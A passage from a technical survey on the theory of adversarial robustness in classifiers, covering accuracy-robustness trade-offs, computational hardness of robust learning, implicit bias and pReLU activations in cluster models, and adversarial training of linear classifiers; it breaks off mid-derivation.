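Raghunathan and colleagues show that a trade-off can come from limited training data alone. In their model the learner predicts a number y = ⟨θ*, x⟩ instead of a class. The data has no noise, and the adversary may make only changes that preserve the right answer, so the true weights θ* have zero standard and robust error. The learner has fewer examples than unknown weights, so many weight vectors fit the data, and it picks the shortest one.

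A version of their three-dimensional example shows how training on correctly labelled perturbations can do harm. Suppose θ* = (1, 0, 1) and the adversary may add (1, 1, −1) to any input, which never changes the right answer. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with y = 1.

1. The shortest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). Their only error is in the first weight.
2. Robust training adds the perturbed input (1, 1, 0), also with y = 1. The shortest weights that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1).
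3. The adversary's change no longer affects the prediction. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right, is now off by 0.5.

How much this matters depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 10. The average squared error on ordinary inputs then rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Choosing the shortest weights treats all directions alike, although an error in the second weight adds ten times as much to the average squared error as an equal error in the first. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm can't occur if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training inputs and their perturbations together determine every weight. With enough data, this kind of trade-off vanishes.

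Unlabelled inputs can remove the loss of accuracy sooner, because they show which directions matter. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a form of self-training that starts from the ordinary solution. Among all weights that fit the labelled data and give predictions that the adversary's changes don't affect, it picks those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary solution's. In the example, this gives the weights (10/11, 1/11, 1), with an average squared error of about 0.09.

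With unlimited unlabelled inputs, the learner's standard error provably never exceeds that of the ordinary solution, and its robust error equals its standard error. The first result holds because the true weights satisfy all the constraints, and moving to the nearest point that satisfies a set of linear constraints can't take the learner further from any point that satisfies them.

Early experiments on neural networks gave mixed evidence on whether a shortage of data explains the trade-off in practice. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced standard accuracy by less as they added labelled examples. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved standard accuracy with few examples and reduced it with many.

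Adversarial training gave 87.3% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Adding self-training with Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 extra images raised this to 91.8%, recovering only part of the loss, and raised accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 from 45.8% to 58.5%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and small shifts of the image slightly raised standard accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it further to 95.8%. For small ℓ∞ changes, the loss of standard accuracy has persisted in recent work such as that of Wang and colleagues.

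## Can a robust classifier exist and still be too complex or too costly to find?

On some artificial tasks, a robust classifier exists but is more complex than any the learner considers, or would take impractically long to run or find. On others, robust learning takes little more computation than ordinary learning. Researchers disagree about which kind of task image classification resembles.

### Accurate linear rules that cannot be robust

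*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proposes that robust classification may need more complex classifiers than standard classification does. Its first example is a Bernoulli model in which each coordinate independently equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5.

With 40,000 coordinates, consider the linear rule that adds them all up and predicts the sign of the total:

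1. For an example with label +1, the total has mean 40,000 × 0.02 = 800 and standard deviation 200. The standard error is Φ(−4), about 0.003%.
2. Random changes of up to 0.5 in each coordinate raise the standard deviation only to about 208, and the error to about 0.006%.
3. The adversary shifts every coordinate by 0.5 in the same direction, which moves the total by 20,000. The rule is then wrong on practically every input.

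Other linear rules also fail. For weights w, the average margin is at most 0.02‖w‖₁, and the adversary can reduce the margin by 0.5‖w‖₁. The rule therefore classifies an attacked input correctly only when chance raises the original margin to at least 25 times its average. Nakkiran bounds the probability of this. With the mean per coordinate corrected from the paper's 0.01 to 0.02, the bound implies that every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 11% in any dimension.

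Linear rules also lose a lot of robustness for a small gain in ordinary accuracy. A rule that uses one coordinate is wrong 49% of the time, with or without an attack. A rule that adds up 25 coordinates is wrong on 46% of ordinary inputs and about 99% of inputs under attack.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the problem by first rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1, as Schmidt and colleagues had done to reduce the number of examples needed. Its standard and robust errors are both 0.003%. Nakkiran argues that this distribution does not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although researchers who tried only linear classifiers would see one. In the strong-and-weak-feature model, by contrast, the trade-off applies to every classifier.

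### A robust classifier that takes exponential time

Rounding takes little computation, but being robust in Nakkiran's second example requires a far more complex classifier. Let z be a list of n random bits, and let g be a fixed function that assigns each possible list a 0 or 1 chosen by coin flip. The label is g(z). The input consists of z and one extra number, which is 0 if the label is 0 and ε if the label is 1.

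A classifier that reads the extra number is always right on ordinary inputs, but an adversary with budget ε can set that number to the same value on every input. If ε is below ½, rounding still recovers the bits of z, which determine the label. The classifier must then still compute g, a random function with no pattern to exploit. A table of all 2ⁿ values would work, but for n = 100 it would have about 10³⁰ entries. Nakkiran proves that any classifier that does noticeably better than guessing under attack requires an exponentially large computation.

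Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature. A more realistic version would use a function that is hard only for neural networks up to a certain size.

### Few examples are enough if computing time is unlimited

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) gave evidence that limited computation could make it hard to find a robust classifier, and that a lack of data is probably not the obstacle.

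Their positive theorem assumes a list of F candidate classifiers, at least one of which has robust error of at most δ on each class. The learner computes every candidate's robust error on the training examples and picks the candidate with the lowest. A bad candidate may look good by luck, but the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of examples. To reach a robust error of δ + δ′, the learner therefore needs only about

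(δ + δ′)/δ′² · ln F

examples, up to a constant factor. With one candidate for each of the 2^d patterns of signs in d coordinates, ln F is about 0.69d. The number of examples then grows only in proportion to d, but for d = 10,000 the learner must check about 10³⁰¹⁰ candidates.

The theorem extends to infinite families of distributions that a finite list can approximate. If a neural network with m weights and ℓ layers can generate each class, the number of examples grows roughly like mℓ. Some limit on the variety of possible tasks is necessary. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes data spread over exponentially many points, all far apart, with arbitrary labels. A robust classifier exists for every labelling, but learning it can take exponentially many examples.

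### Hiding the classes in a few directions

The hard task of Bubeck and colleagues starts from two distributions on the number line that have the same low moments, meaning the averages of t, t², t³ and so on. The smallest version shows the idea:

- Distribution A takes the values −1 and 1, each with probability ½.
- Distribution B takes the value 0 with probability ⅔ and the values −1.73 and 1.73 (±√3) with probability ⅙ each.

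For both A and B, the averages of t, t² and t³ are 0, 1 and 0, the same as for a standard normal variable. Yet every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B. Distributions with more values can match more moments, but the gaps between one distribution's values and the other's shrink. Bubeck and colleagues also blur each value slightly.

The construction uses k hidden directions in d-dimensional space. Along each one, one class follows A and the other follows B. In all other directions, both classes are standard normal. A classifier given the hidden directions can check whether most of an input's k values along them are close to those of A or of B. It is robust because an adversary would have to change many of these values at once. To a learner without the hidden directions, both classes look like the same Gaussian cloud. By the positive theorem, on the order of d examples are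 enough to identify the directions, but the learner would have to search through exponentially many possibilities.

Finally, they add a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can easily learn to separate the classes perfectly using this coordinate, but an adversary with a budget above ρ can erase the difference.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that robust learning is hard for statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a function q(x, y) with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of q over the distribution, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples, and it must succeed whatever the errors are. According to Reyzin's survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), a learner can answer one query by averaging q over roughly 1/τ² examples, or about 10,000 for τ = 0.01.

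For any given query, the average over either class is almost the same as over a Gaussian cloud for all but a tiny fraction of the possible hidden directions, so each answer rules out very few of them. To learn robustly, the algorithm needs exponentially many queries in a power of d, even if τ is extremely small. This holds for any budget above ρ, even though a classifier exists that withstands much larger changes.

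### Which learning methods the theorem covers

Many common methods are statistical-query methods, which use the data only through averages. Bubeck and colleagues include logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent in this class. According to *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012), researchers had found statistical-query versions of every known learning technique except Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) also classifies gradient descent as a statistical-query method.

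Gaussian elimination can learn parities, which are functions that label an input by whether the sum of a hidden subset of its n bits is odd. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, so slightly more than n examples are usually enough. Reyzin explains that a statistical-query algorithm can't learn parities efficiently, because the 2ⁿ possible parities are uncorrelated with one another.

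Nearest-neighbour classification also falls outside this class of algorithms, because it compares inputs with individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues expect it to fail on their task too, since an input's distances to the two classes have very similar distributions, but they have no proof.

Stochastic gradient descent isn't always limited to what statistical-query algorithms can do. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed that its power depends on the batch size b (the number of examples averaged per step) and the precision ρ of the gradients. If b is well above log(n)/ρ² for inputs with n coordinates, it can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm. If b is below 1/(8ρ), it can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. With gradients rounded to the nearest 0.001, the imitation result applies to batches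 of fewer than 125 examples, while the limitation is proved only for batches of many millions. But the imitation requires a network designed for the purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks can solve the hard task.

Lattice reduction, a method for finding short whole-number combinations of vectors, is another exception. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) uses it to find a single hidden direction from 2d examples in polynomial time. The method works if the data take a few exact values along that direction, or come exponentially close to them. The task of Bubeck and colleagues blurs the values far more than that. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) likewise notes that its lattice method doesn't overcome the known statistical-query bounds, because those bounds use blurred values.

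### Hardness based on cryptography

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard cryptographic assumption to rule out all fast algorithms. One class consists of random bit strings and the other of outputs from a pseudorandom generator. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a random one. This one has a trapdoor that lets anyone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number tell the difference. An extra coordinate again reveals the label until the adversary erases it.

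A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are rare. For example, 500-bit seeds produce at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit strings, so a random string is almost never close to an output. But a fast learner that did clearly better than chance under attack would break the cryptographic assumption.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that the trapdoor gives a fast classifier only against a few flipped bits, because the classifier must try every combination of flips. They used error-correcting codes, which can repair damaged strings, to build a task with a fast classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. If one-way functions exist, learning any useful robust classifier for this task is hard. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most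 of cryptography depends on them.

Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) gives a task on which a classifier is robust because the adversary has limited computing power. Whether this can work for image classification is an open question.

### Building a robust classifier from an accurate one

An accurate classifier is easy to find in all of these hard-to-learn tasks. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* describes a general way to convert such a classifier into one that is robust to ℓ2 changes:

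1. Divide the space at random into cells whose diameter is smaller than the distance between the classes.
2. In each cell, find the accurate classifier's most common answer on the real data there.
3. Give that answer for every input in the cell.

No cell contains data from both classes, so a cell's common answer is wrong only if the original classifier is wrong on at least half of the cell's data. The standard error therefore at most doubles. An adversary can change the answer only by moving an input into another cell.

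The guaranteed robustness is very small in high dimension. For the concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, a cube of diameter 0.3 has sides of 0.013, and each point must be far enough from all 1,000 walls. Keeping 90% of points safe this way limits the perturbation budget to about a millionth, whereas the rule based on distance from the origin withstands perturbations of 0.15. With cells made from overlapping balls, the budget shrinks like 1/d instead of 1/d^1.5, where d is the dimension. If the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d.

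The method also needs enough unlabelled examples to fill the important cells, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the dimension. It can use artificial points instead, but only if the accurate classifier behaves similarly on them and on real data. A fast method that converted accurate classifiers into robust ones for every task would break the cryptographic assumptions above, because the tasks built on those assumptions have accurate classifiers that are trivial to find.

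### Robust learning at almost the ordinary cost

In the task with hidden directions, the inputs only look Gaussian. When they really are Gaussian, Lange and colleagues prove that robust learning can be nearly as fast as ordinary learning. They consider classifiers for which, at every distance r, at most a share Kr of inputs lies within ℓ2 distance r of the decision boundary. Their algorithm finds a classifier with a standard error at most ε above the best of these. The share of inputs within r of its own boundary is at most a constant times Kr. If Kr is no larger than about ε, the running time is roughly

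d^(K²/ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the best known time for learning without robustness.

Earlier algorithms fitted a polynomial to the labels and classified inputs by its sign, which could leave a large share of inputs close to a decision boundary. Preventing this directly would require computing the polynomial's highest and lowest values near each input, which is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra variable a, an idea proposed by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. They require Q to increase at least as fast with a as it does in any direction of x.

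If y is within distance r of x, moving from x to y can raise Q by at most as much as reducing a from r to 0 lowers it, so Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The same argument gives Q(y, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r). Two evaluations of Q therefore bound the effect of any attack within the budget. The actual algorithm enforces the requirement only approximately, and the proof allows for this.

The running time is polynomial in d for fixed K and ε, but it is far from practical because the exponent is about 100 even with K = 1 and ε = 0.1. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) had proved a similar result in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, which compares the learned classifier only with the best linear classifier but allows a wider range of input distributions.

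### Does hardness explain fragile image classifiers?

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn suggest that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable result of limited computation. Their hard task and Nakkiran's second example both contain an easy clue that small changes can erase and a robust clue that is much harder to use. Images could plausibly have the same structure. The robustness of human vision shows that a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't refute their suggestion, because a computer may still be unable to learn such a classifier quickly from examples.

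Degwekar and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that a fast algorithm for learning robust image classifiers probably exists but hasn't been found yet. They prove that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield one-way functions, and that some such tasks would even yield a form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if image classification yielded either. In their theorem, "hard" means that a single efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner, so the result doesn't exclude milder kinds of hardness.

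The results on photographs fit the optimistic view better. In the hard-to-learn tasks, fast learners do little better than chance under attack. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, adversarially trained networks reach 50% to 60% accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. CIFAR-10 is therefore not hard in this extreme sense, though a milder computational barrier could still explain some of the remaining errors. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether robust learning is computationally hard on natural distributions. On the concentric spheres, a fast, simple method succeeds where trained networks failed, so fragile networks are not in themselves evidence of hardness.

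## Can ordinary training find a robust classifier?

Ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, can find a robust classifier, but whether it does may depend on details of the network that hardly affect its accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from the orthonormal-cluster model, where training a standard two-layer network gives an accurate but fragile classifier. The same kind of training with a different activation function gives one almost as robust as any classifier can be.

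Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and the training method determines which one the network ends up with. Researchers call a method's tendency to reach one kind of solution its implicit bias. They often credit implicit bias for neural networks' good performance on new data, but it can also lead to fragile classifiers.

### Many clusters, two labels

The model has K clusters. Cluster k has a centre μₖ, which is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to all the other centres. An example comes from a randomly chosen cluster k:

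x = μₖ + (α/√d)·z,

where z is drawn as in the Gaussian model. The noise has a total length of about α. The first K₁ clusters have label +1 and the other K₂ have label −1. The learner sees the label but not the cluster, as if someone had sorted handwritten digits into "even" and "odd" without saying which digit each one was.

Any two centres are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, whatever the dimension. When the noise is small, each class is concentrated around a few well-separated points, so a robust classifier exists. If training produces a fragile one, the cause is something other than the data.

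The learner is a two-layer ReLU network. Neuron j outputs ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ if this is positive and zero otherwise, and the network outputs the sum of these values weighted by vⱼ.

### A robust network that training misses

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* proves that gradient flow on such a network finds a classifier that is accurate but fragile. Its cluster centres have length √d, so the distances below are divided by √d. If K is not too large for the dimension and there are at least K·(ln d)² training examples, the network has a small standard error once gradient flow reaches a low enough loss. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, an ℓ2 change of length proportional to 1/√K makes the network misclassify almost every input.

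The attack moves every positive example by the same amount, away from the sum of the positive centres and towards the sum of the negative ones, and moves negative examples the opposite way. Because it depends only on the data distribution, the same perturbation makes every network that gradient flow might produce misclassify, whatever the number of neurons or the starting weights.

Yet a robust network of the same kind exists. It has one neuron per cluster, and each neuron responds only when the input's component along that cluster's centre exceeds ½. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation longer than 1/8, regardless of the number of clusters. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already proved a similar result, but only for attacks on the training examples.

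Both papers rely on a known property of gradient flow with the usual classification losses. Once the network classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss, the direction of its weights converges to a stationary point of this problem:

minimise the sum of all squared weights, with a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

A simple calculation shows why small weights favour a fragile network. Suppose there are 50 positive and 50 negative clusters, no noise and no biases.

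- **One neuron per cluster.** Each neuron needs a weight vector of length 1 and an output weight of size 1, so its squared weights add up to 2. The total for 100 neurons is 200.
- **One neuron per class.** The positive neuron has weights w = a(μ₁ + … + μ₅₀) and output weight v. Its output on each positive centre is va, which must be 1. The squared weights add up to 50a² + v², which is at least 2√50 ≈ 14.1. The total for both neurons is about 28.

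The weights can therefore be much smaller when 50 clusters share one neuron. This comparison is only an illustration, because the theorem covers all stationary points, including any that don't have the smallest possible weights.

### Two critical radii

Min and Vidal worked out how robust each of these two solutions is. Write cₖ = ⟨μₖ, x⟩ for the component of an input along centre k. The averaging classifier has one neuron per class and computes

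F(x) = max(0, sum of cₖ over positive clusters) − max(0, sum of cₖ over negative clusters).

The cluster-wise classifier has one neuron per cluster and raises each neuron's output to a power p:

Fₚ(x) = sum of max(0, cₖ)^p over positive clusters − sum of max(0, cₖ)^p over negative clusters.

Without noise, a typical positive example is μ₁, with c₁ = 1 and every other component zero. Suppose the adversary changes each cₖ by δₖ.

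For the averaging classifier, let P be the sum of the positive components and N the sum of the negative ones. Before the attack, P = 1 and N = 0. The classifier stays correct as long as P remains greater than both N and zero after the attack.

1. To bring P down to N, the adversary must lower P − N by 1. This difference contains all K changes δₖ, each with a plus or minus sign, so a change of length r can lower it by at most r√K. The adversary needs r ≥ 1/√K.
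2. To bring P down to zero, the adversary can use only the K₁ positive components and needs r ≥ 1/√K₁, which is larger.
3. Lowering every positive component by 1/K and raising every negative one by 1/K produces a tie, and this change has length exactly 1/√K.

The critical radius of the averaging classifier is therefore 1/√K.

For the cluster-wise classifier with p ≥ 2, moving μ₁ halfway to a negative centre takes a change of length √2/2 and produces a tie, (½)^p − (½)^p = 0, and no shorter change does so. Suppose the attack lowers c₁ by a and changes the negative components by a total length b, with a² + b² < ½.

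1. Since a + b is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), it is less than 1. Therefore 1 − a > b.
2. The positive part of Fₚ is at least (1 − a)^p.
3. The negative part is at most the sum of |δₖ|^p over the negative clusters, which is at most b^p when p ≥ 2.

So Fₚ stays positive, and the critical radius is √2/2 ≈ 0.71 for any number of clusters.

With K = 100, the two radii are 0.1 and 0.71. The attack of length 0.1 changes each of the 100 components by 0.01, but the averaging classifier adds up these changes. If each class has 50 clusters, P falls from 1 to 0.5 and N rises from 0 to 0.5. For the cluster-wise classifier with p = 3, the same attack lowers the positive part from 1 to 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 and raises the negative part to 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005.

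Without the power (p = 1), the cluster-wise classifier would still add up 50 small negative components and fail at a radius of 1/√51 ≈ 0.14. The robust ReLU network described earlier avoids this because its threshold of ½ also suppresses small components.

Min and Vidal prove that, with noise, both radii are still approximately right with high probability if d/α² is much larger than K² log K.

### An activation that penalises the angle

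Min and Vidal proposed a new activation, the polynomial ReLU or pReLU, to make training find the cluster-wise solution. A pReLU neuron outputs

max(0, ⟨w, x⟩)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between w and x. With p = 1 the factor is 1, so the neuron is an ordinary ReLU. With p = 3 the factor is cos², which shrinks the output as the angle grows.

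A neuron that points along the sum of 50 centres has a cosine of 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 with each of them, so for p = 3 the penalty divides its output by 50, and it needs much larger weights to reach a margin of 1. The total of squared weights for the two averaging neurons rises from 28 to about 1,414, while one neuron per cluster still needs 200. For general p, the averaging neuron for a class of 50 clusters needs a total of at least 2 · 50^(p/2), compared with 2 · 50 for separate neurons, so keeping the weights small favours separate neurons once p exceeds 2.

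Min and Vidal give a different explanation, based on the start of training. If all the weights begin very small, the neurons first turn towards certain directions and only later grow. In the noiseless case, a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards

the sum of yₖ · cos^(p−1)(μₖ, w) · μₖ over the centres that activate it,

where yₖ is the label of cluster k. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with two positive centres, a ratio of 2 to 1.

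- With p = 1, both centres pull equally hard. The ratio moves towards 1 to 1, and the neuron ends up pointing at their average.
- With p = 3, the pulls are 0.36 and 0.09, a ratio of 4 to 1. The neuron turns further towards the first centre until it points almost exactly at it.
- With p = 2, the pulls have the same 2 to 1 ratio as the cosines, so the balance doesn't change.

The behaviour again switches at p = 2. But if p is too large, the neuron gives almost no output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as w, so the gradients become tiny and training stalls.

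### From conjecture to theorem

In 2024 Min and Vidal proved their results on the two critical radii, but their analysis of training was partial and covered only data consisting of the exact cluster centres. They conjectured that gradient flow from small random weights leads a ReLU network to the averaging classifier and a pReLU network with p ≥ 3 to the cluster-wise classifier. Researchers have since proved versions of both parts of the conjecture.

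In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the ReLU half. They analysed gradient descent with finite steps instead of gradient flow, and trained only the first layer. After a limited number of steps, every positive neuron points almost exactly along the sum of the positive centres and every negative neuron along the sum of the negative ones, which they call feature averaging. Their proof requires the dimension to be at least of order K¹⁰ and the number of examples at least of order K⁷. For ten clusters, that means ten billion dimensions and ten million examples, up to constants, but they saw the same averaging in a simulation with 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

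Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the pReLU half for every p > 2. They first determined the largest attack that any classifier can withstand. If an example from a positive cluster and one from a negative cluster have the same noise, they are √2 apart, and their midpoint is √2/2 from each. Whatever label a classifier gives the midpoint, an attack of size √2/2 can fool it on one of the two examples. Pairing as many positive and negative clusters as possible shows that the robust error at this attack size is at least the smaller of K₁/K and K₂/K. With balanced classes this bound is ½, which is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

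Just below this limit, the Bayes classifier is almost always right. It in effect returns the label of the nearest centre. With 100 clusters, 10,000 dimensions and noise vectors the same length as the centres (α = 1), the paper's bound guarantees that the classifier withstands ℓ2 changes of 0.55 on at least 99.98% of inputs. So in high dimension, the most accurate classifier in this model is also nearly the most robust.

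Their main theorem shows that gradient flow on a pReLU network comes close to the cluster-wise classifier without seeing any adversarial examples. The trained network withstands changes of up to √2/2 minus a term that shrinks with the noise, roughly like α^(2/p). The theorem has several conditions:

- **Noise and dimension.** The noise α must be small enough, and the dimension must be at least of order 1/α².
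- **Examples.** The training set has the same number of examples from every cluster. This number must be at least of order 1/α² but less than exponential in 1/α², because a larger sample would contain outliers that the proof can't handle.
- **Initialisation.** The weights must start extremely small, at a scale of about α^(8K), and each output weight must equal the length of its neuron's weight vector in size. Each neuron's direction must also start clearly closer to one centre of its class than to the others, or well away from all of them.
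- **Width.** The theorem sets no other minimum, but every centre needs at least one neuron of the right sign that starts closest to it. The network therefore has at least K neurons.
- **Loss and stopping time.** Training uses the squared error, and the guarantee covers a limited period of training.

The condition on initialisation is the least realistic. With ten clusters and α = 0.1, a scale of α^(8K) is 10⁻⁸⁰. Random weights also fail the condition on directions, because in high dimension a random vector is almost perpendicular to every centre and so isn't clearly closer to any one of them. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, a random start at a scale of 10⁻⁷ still led to the cluster-wise classifier, though the neurons took longer to turn. The theorem's conditions are probably stronger than necessary, but nobody has yet proved the result for a random start.

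Other simulations by Min and Vidal show that robustness depends strongly on the choice of model. With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness. An ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a network with smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier were all fragile.

Without the division by ‖w‖^(p−1), the network can still compute exactly the same functions, because the output weights can absorb the missing factor, but training found a fragile classifier. Training the original pReLU network from larger initial weights also produced a fragile classifier, although a robust solution was available in both cases.

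### Clusters in real images

In 2024 Min and Vidal also tested pReLU on real images, with ordinary instead of very small starting weights. They trained two-layer networks with 500 neurons on MNIST, both to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise the individual digits. In both tasks, larger values of p gave more robust networks. They reported these accuracies under several attacks:

| Test on MNIST | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
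|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| ℓ2 budget 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| ℓ2 budget 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

Robustness improved with almost no loss of standard accuracy. But even the best network lost more than a third of its accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 0.1, and stronger attacks might reduce robust accuracy further. The cluster theory only partly explains the gain. The hidden layer's outputs were more varied than those of a ReLU network, but the neurons did not represent individual digits.

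Clusters are easier to find in a pretrained network's features. Min and Vidal extracted these features from the photographs in Caltech256, merged the dataset's 256 classes into ten arbitrary groups, and trained two-layer networks to predict the group from them. Accuracy and robustness both rose with p.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* also relies on clustered features, which it models as a Gaussian mixture. On CIFAR-10 it reports 90.1% standard accuracy, with certified accuracies of 78.2% for ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5 and 40.5% for size 1. Its feature extractor comes from an adversarially trained model, so these results aren't evidence that ordinary training can find a robust classifier. The certificates are also weaker than a full proof because they depend on an estimate of how strongly the features respond to changes in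 the image.

### What finer labels change

Li and colleagues found another way to avoid averaging, which keeps the ordinary ReLU. They label each training example with its cluster and train a network with one output per cluster. To classify an input as positive or negative, they sum the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. They prove that each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting classifier withstands perturbations whose size does not depend on the number of clusters. This size is the largest possible up to a constant factor.

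The new labels help because they change what counts as a mistake. With two labels, examples from all positive clusters pull a positive neuron in their direction. With cluster labels, an example from any cluster other than the neuron's own pushes the neuron away, even if the two clusters belong to the same class.

Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that identifies the cluster correctly on almost every input but is still fragile. Its neuron for cluster j points along μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in the same class. Without noise, an input at μ₁ produces an output of 2 from its own neuron, 1 from the others in its class and 0 from the rest, so the network identifies the cluster correctly. But with 50 clusters per class, a change of length 0.2 along the averaged directions is enough to flip the class. In this setting, the implicit bias of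 gradient descent helps by steering training away from this solution.

Li and colleagues also trained deep networks on MNIST digits sorted by parity and on CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into two groups of five classes. Networks trained with all ten labels were more robust on the two-group task than networks trained with only the two group labels. The benefit is limited, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train with ten labels and are still easy to fool. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks also combine smaller features within each class, such as parts of an object, and that labeling those features would further improve robustness.

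### The choice of algorithm and the time it takes

The training algorithm also affects which solution a network reaches. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, on another problem with Gaussian clusters. Gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network learned a linear rule whose boundary was closer to the data than necessary, while Adam learned a nonlinear rule closer to the Bayes classifier. But Adam does not always make networks robust, since Min and Vidal used it for all their MNIST networks and the ReLU networks were still by far the most fragile.

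Even when training converges to the most robust solution, it may do so very slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU neurons trained on two points, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary lies at 0. The boundary's position during training is a fraction whose numerator converges to a constant set by the starting weights. The denominator grows only like ln t after t steps, because the gradients shrink as the network becomes more confident. The boundary therefore approaches 0 at a rate of 1/ln t for almost all starting weights. Halving its distance from 0 requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion.

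Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that guarantees for gradient flow, such as Min and Vidal's, don't account for this slow convergence. The slow rate doesn't directly apply to the pReLU theorem, which uses the squared error and needs training time that grows only like log(1/α). In Min and Vidal's simulations, gradient descent came close to the cluster-wise classifier within 600 steps. Slow convergence may also matter little in practice, since a boundary at 0.1 in the two-point problem still withstands any change smaller than 0.9.

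## What can be proved about adversarial training?

For linear classifiers, theorists can often compute exactly what adversarial training produces in high dimension. For two-layer networks, they have proved that adversarial training finds a robust classifier on some kinds of data. They have also found toy models in which it never settles on a solution, or makes a classifier less robust than ordinary training would.

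In a deep network, adversarial training combines two hard searches, one for the worst perturbation and one for good weights. Changing the weights changes the worst perturbation, so a proof has to account for both searches at once. With a linear classifier, the first search is unnecessary because a formula gives the worst perturbation directly.

### From a search to a penalty

Take a loss ℓ that depends only on the margin y⟨w, x⟩ and falls as the margin grows, as the logistic loss does. Adversarial training of a linear classifier then minimises the average of

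max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( y⟨w, x + δ⟩ ).

As in the robust-error formula for the Gaussian model, the adversary can lower every margin by at most ε‖w‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget and ε‖w‖₁ under an ℓ∞ budget. Because the loss falls as the margin grows, the maximum is

ℓ( y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖ ),

with the norm that fits the budget.

The adversary's effect is now a penalty on the size of the weights. If ℓ is also convex, the new objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

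The penalty resembles regularisation, a standard technique that adds a multiple of the weights' norm to the loss. But here it sits inside the loss, so it doesn't count equally for every example. For small ε,

ℓ(m − ε‖w‖) ≈ ℓ(m) + ε‖w‖ · |ℓ′(m)|,

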